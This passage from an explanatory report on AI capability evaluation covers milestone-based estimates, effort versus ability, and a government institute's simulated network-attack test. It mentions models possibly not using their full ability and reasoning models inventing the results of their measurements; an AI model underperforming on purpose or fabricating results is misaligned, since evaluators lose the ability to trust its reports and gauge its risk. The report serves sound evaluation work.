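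For the third check, the researchers led Google's models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, asking for each block's height and then for the tower. The models usually did better than when they did the whole task unaided, so the length of the text can't fully explain the shortfall. The procedure also tells the model what to do next and keeps it on one block until it submits an answer. This guidance would help a model that can't manage several subtasks at once just as much as one that doesn't make the effort.

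Further experiments could separate the two explanations. A tester could require ten measurements of every block within the full task. If the model then did as well as predicted, the problem was too few measurements, though this wouldn't settle why it had stopped early. If it still chose the wrong blocks, it would have trouble using the measurements. The tester could also supply the same ten readings in both settings to remove any difference in effort spent on measuring. Finally, the prompt could reward accuracy without advising on method, which would show how much of the gap the model can close with an incentive. An improvement would be evidence of unused ability, but no improvement would leave both explanations open because the prompt might not have worked as intended.

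The number of measurements a model takes is at least a visible sign of effort, which some other results lack. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when told exactly which towers to build, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. Trouble combining planning and building seems just as likely an explanation as a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early may be following that training rather than the goal in the prompt.

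The prediction could also be wrong, because it treats a model's result on a subtask as the best it can do. A model that takes too few measurements even when it has only one block to measure will seem less able than it is, and its score will be too high. The experiments excluded unfinished runs. They also excluded reasoning models, which tended to invent the results of their measurements, though newer ones may behave differently.

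### Average progress and completed runs

Some tests start an agent at the beginning of a task and measure how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average but finished the whole attack in only three of ten runs. Those three runs account for 96 of the 220 steps completed across all ten, so the other seven averaged fewer than 18.

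A model that completes 22 of 32 steps on average gets through 69% of the attack. That percentage doesn't measure how often the model finishes the attack or how often it gets a step right. An agent that got each step right 69% of the time, with no second tries, would complete the attack about once in 160,000 runs. The average is still useful for comparing models that never finish, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 16 steps on average.

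Runs that start at the beginning also give little evidence about late stages, because few of them get there. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) reports an example from computer security agents. In most of the failures that made Gemini 2.5 Flash seem poor at reusing something from an earlier stage, it had never reached the state it was supposed to reuse. To judge that skill, a tester should count only the runs that got far enough to need it, or start the agent at that point.

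### What to report with a milestone estimate

A reader can't judge a milestone estimate without knowing how each subtask started. The tester should report whether a person or the agent produced the starting state, how many different starting states there were, whether the agent could see its earlier work, and how much of its message or token budget was left. An agent that begins the last stage with a full budget has an advantage over one that used most of its budget to get there.

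The report should also state how much progress a failure erases. A coding agent usually keeps its code after a failed test, so it can continue from where it left off. An agent that triggers an alarm on a network may lose all its access. If the tester doesn't know which case is closer to the real task, it is safer to calculate the risk for both.

Any limit on risk needs a number of attempts, and the tester must state whether an attempt means a single milestone or a complete run. In the example with a full restart, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' exact limit is 185 attempts at single milestones or 166 complete runs. The two numbers are close because most runs would end at the first milestone. The tester should also fix the number of tests in advance. Stopping as soon as the record looks good enough, or choosing which milestones to count after seeing the results, would make the stated confidence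 level wrong.

Finally, the tester should do some full runs, even if there are too few to measure the success rate precisely. For the folder task, the milestone estimate was 39%. At that rate, ten full runs would produce eight or more successes only about 1% of the time, so ten runs could have been enough to reveal the error. When success is much rarer, all the full runs will probably fail, but they still show whether the agent follows the expected route and the state of its work at each milestone. The tester can then restart the agent from those states. If it passes the next milestone more often from any of them than from the prepared state, tests from the prepared state don't give an upper limit on how well it will do in use.
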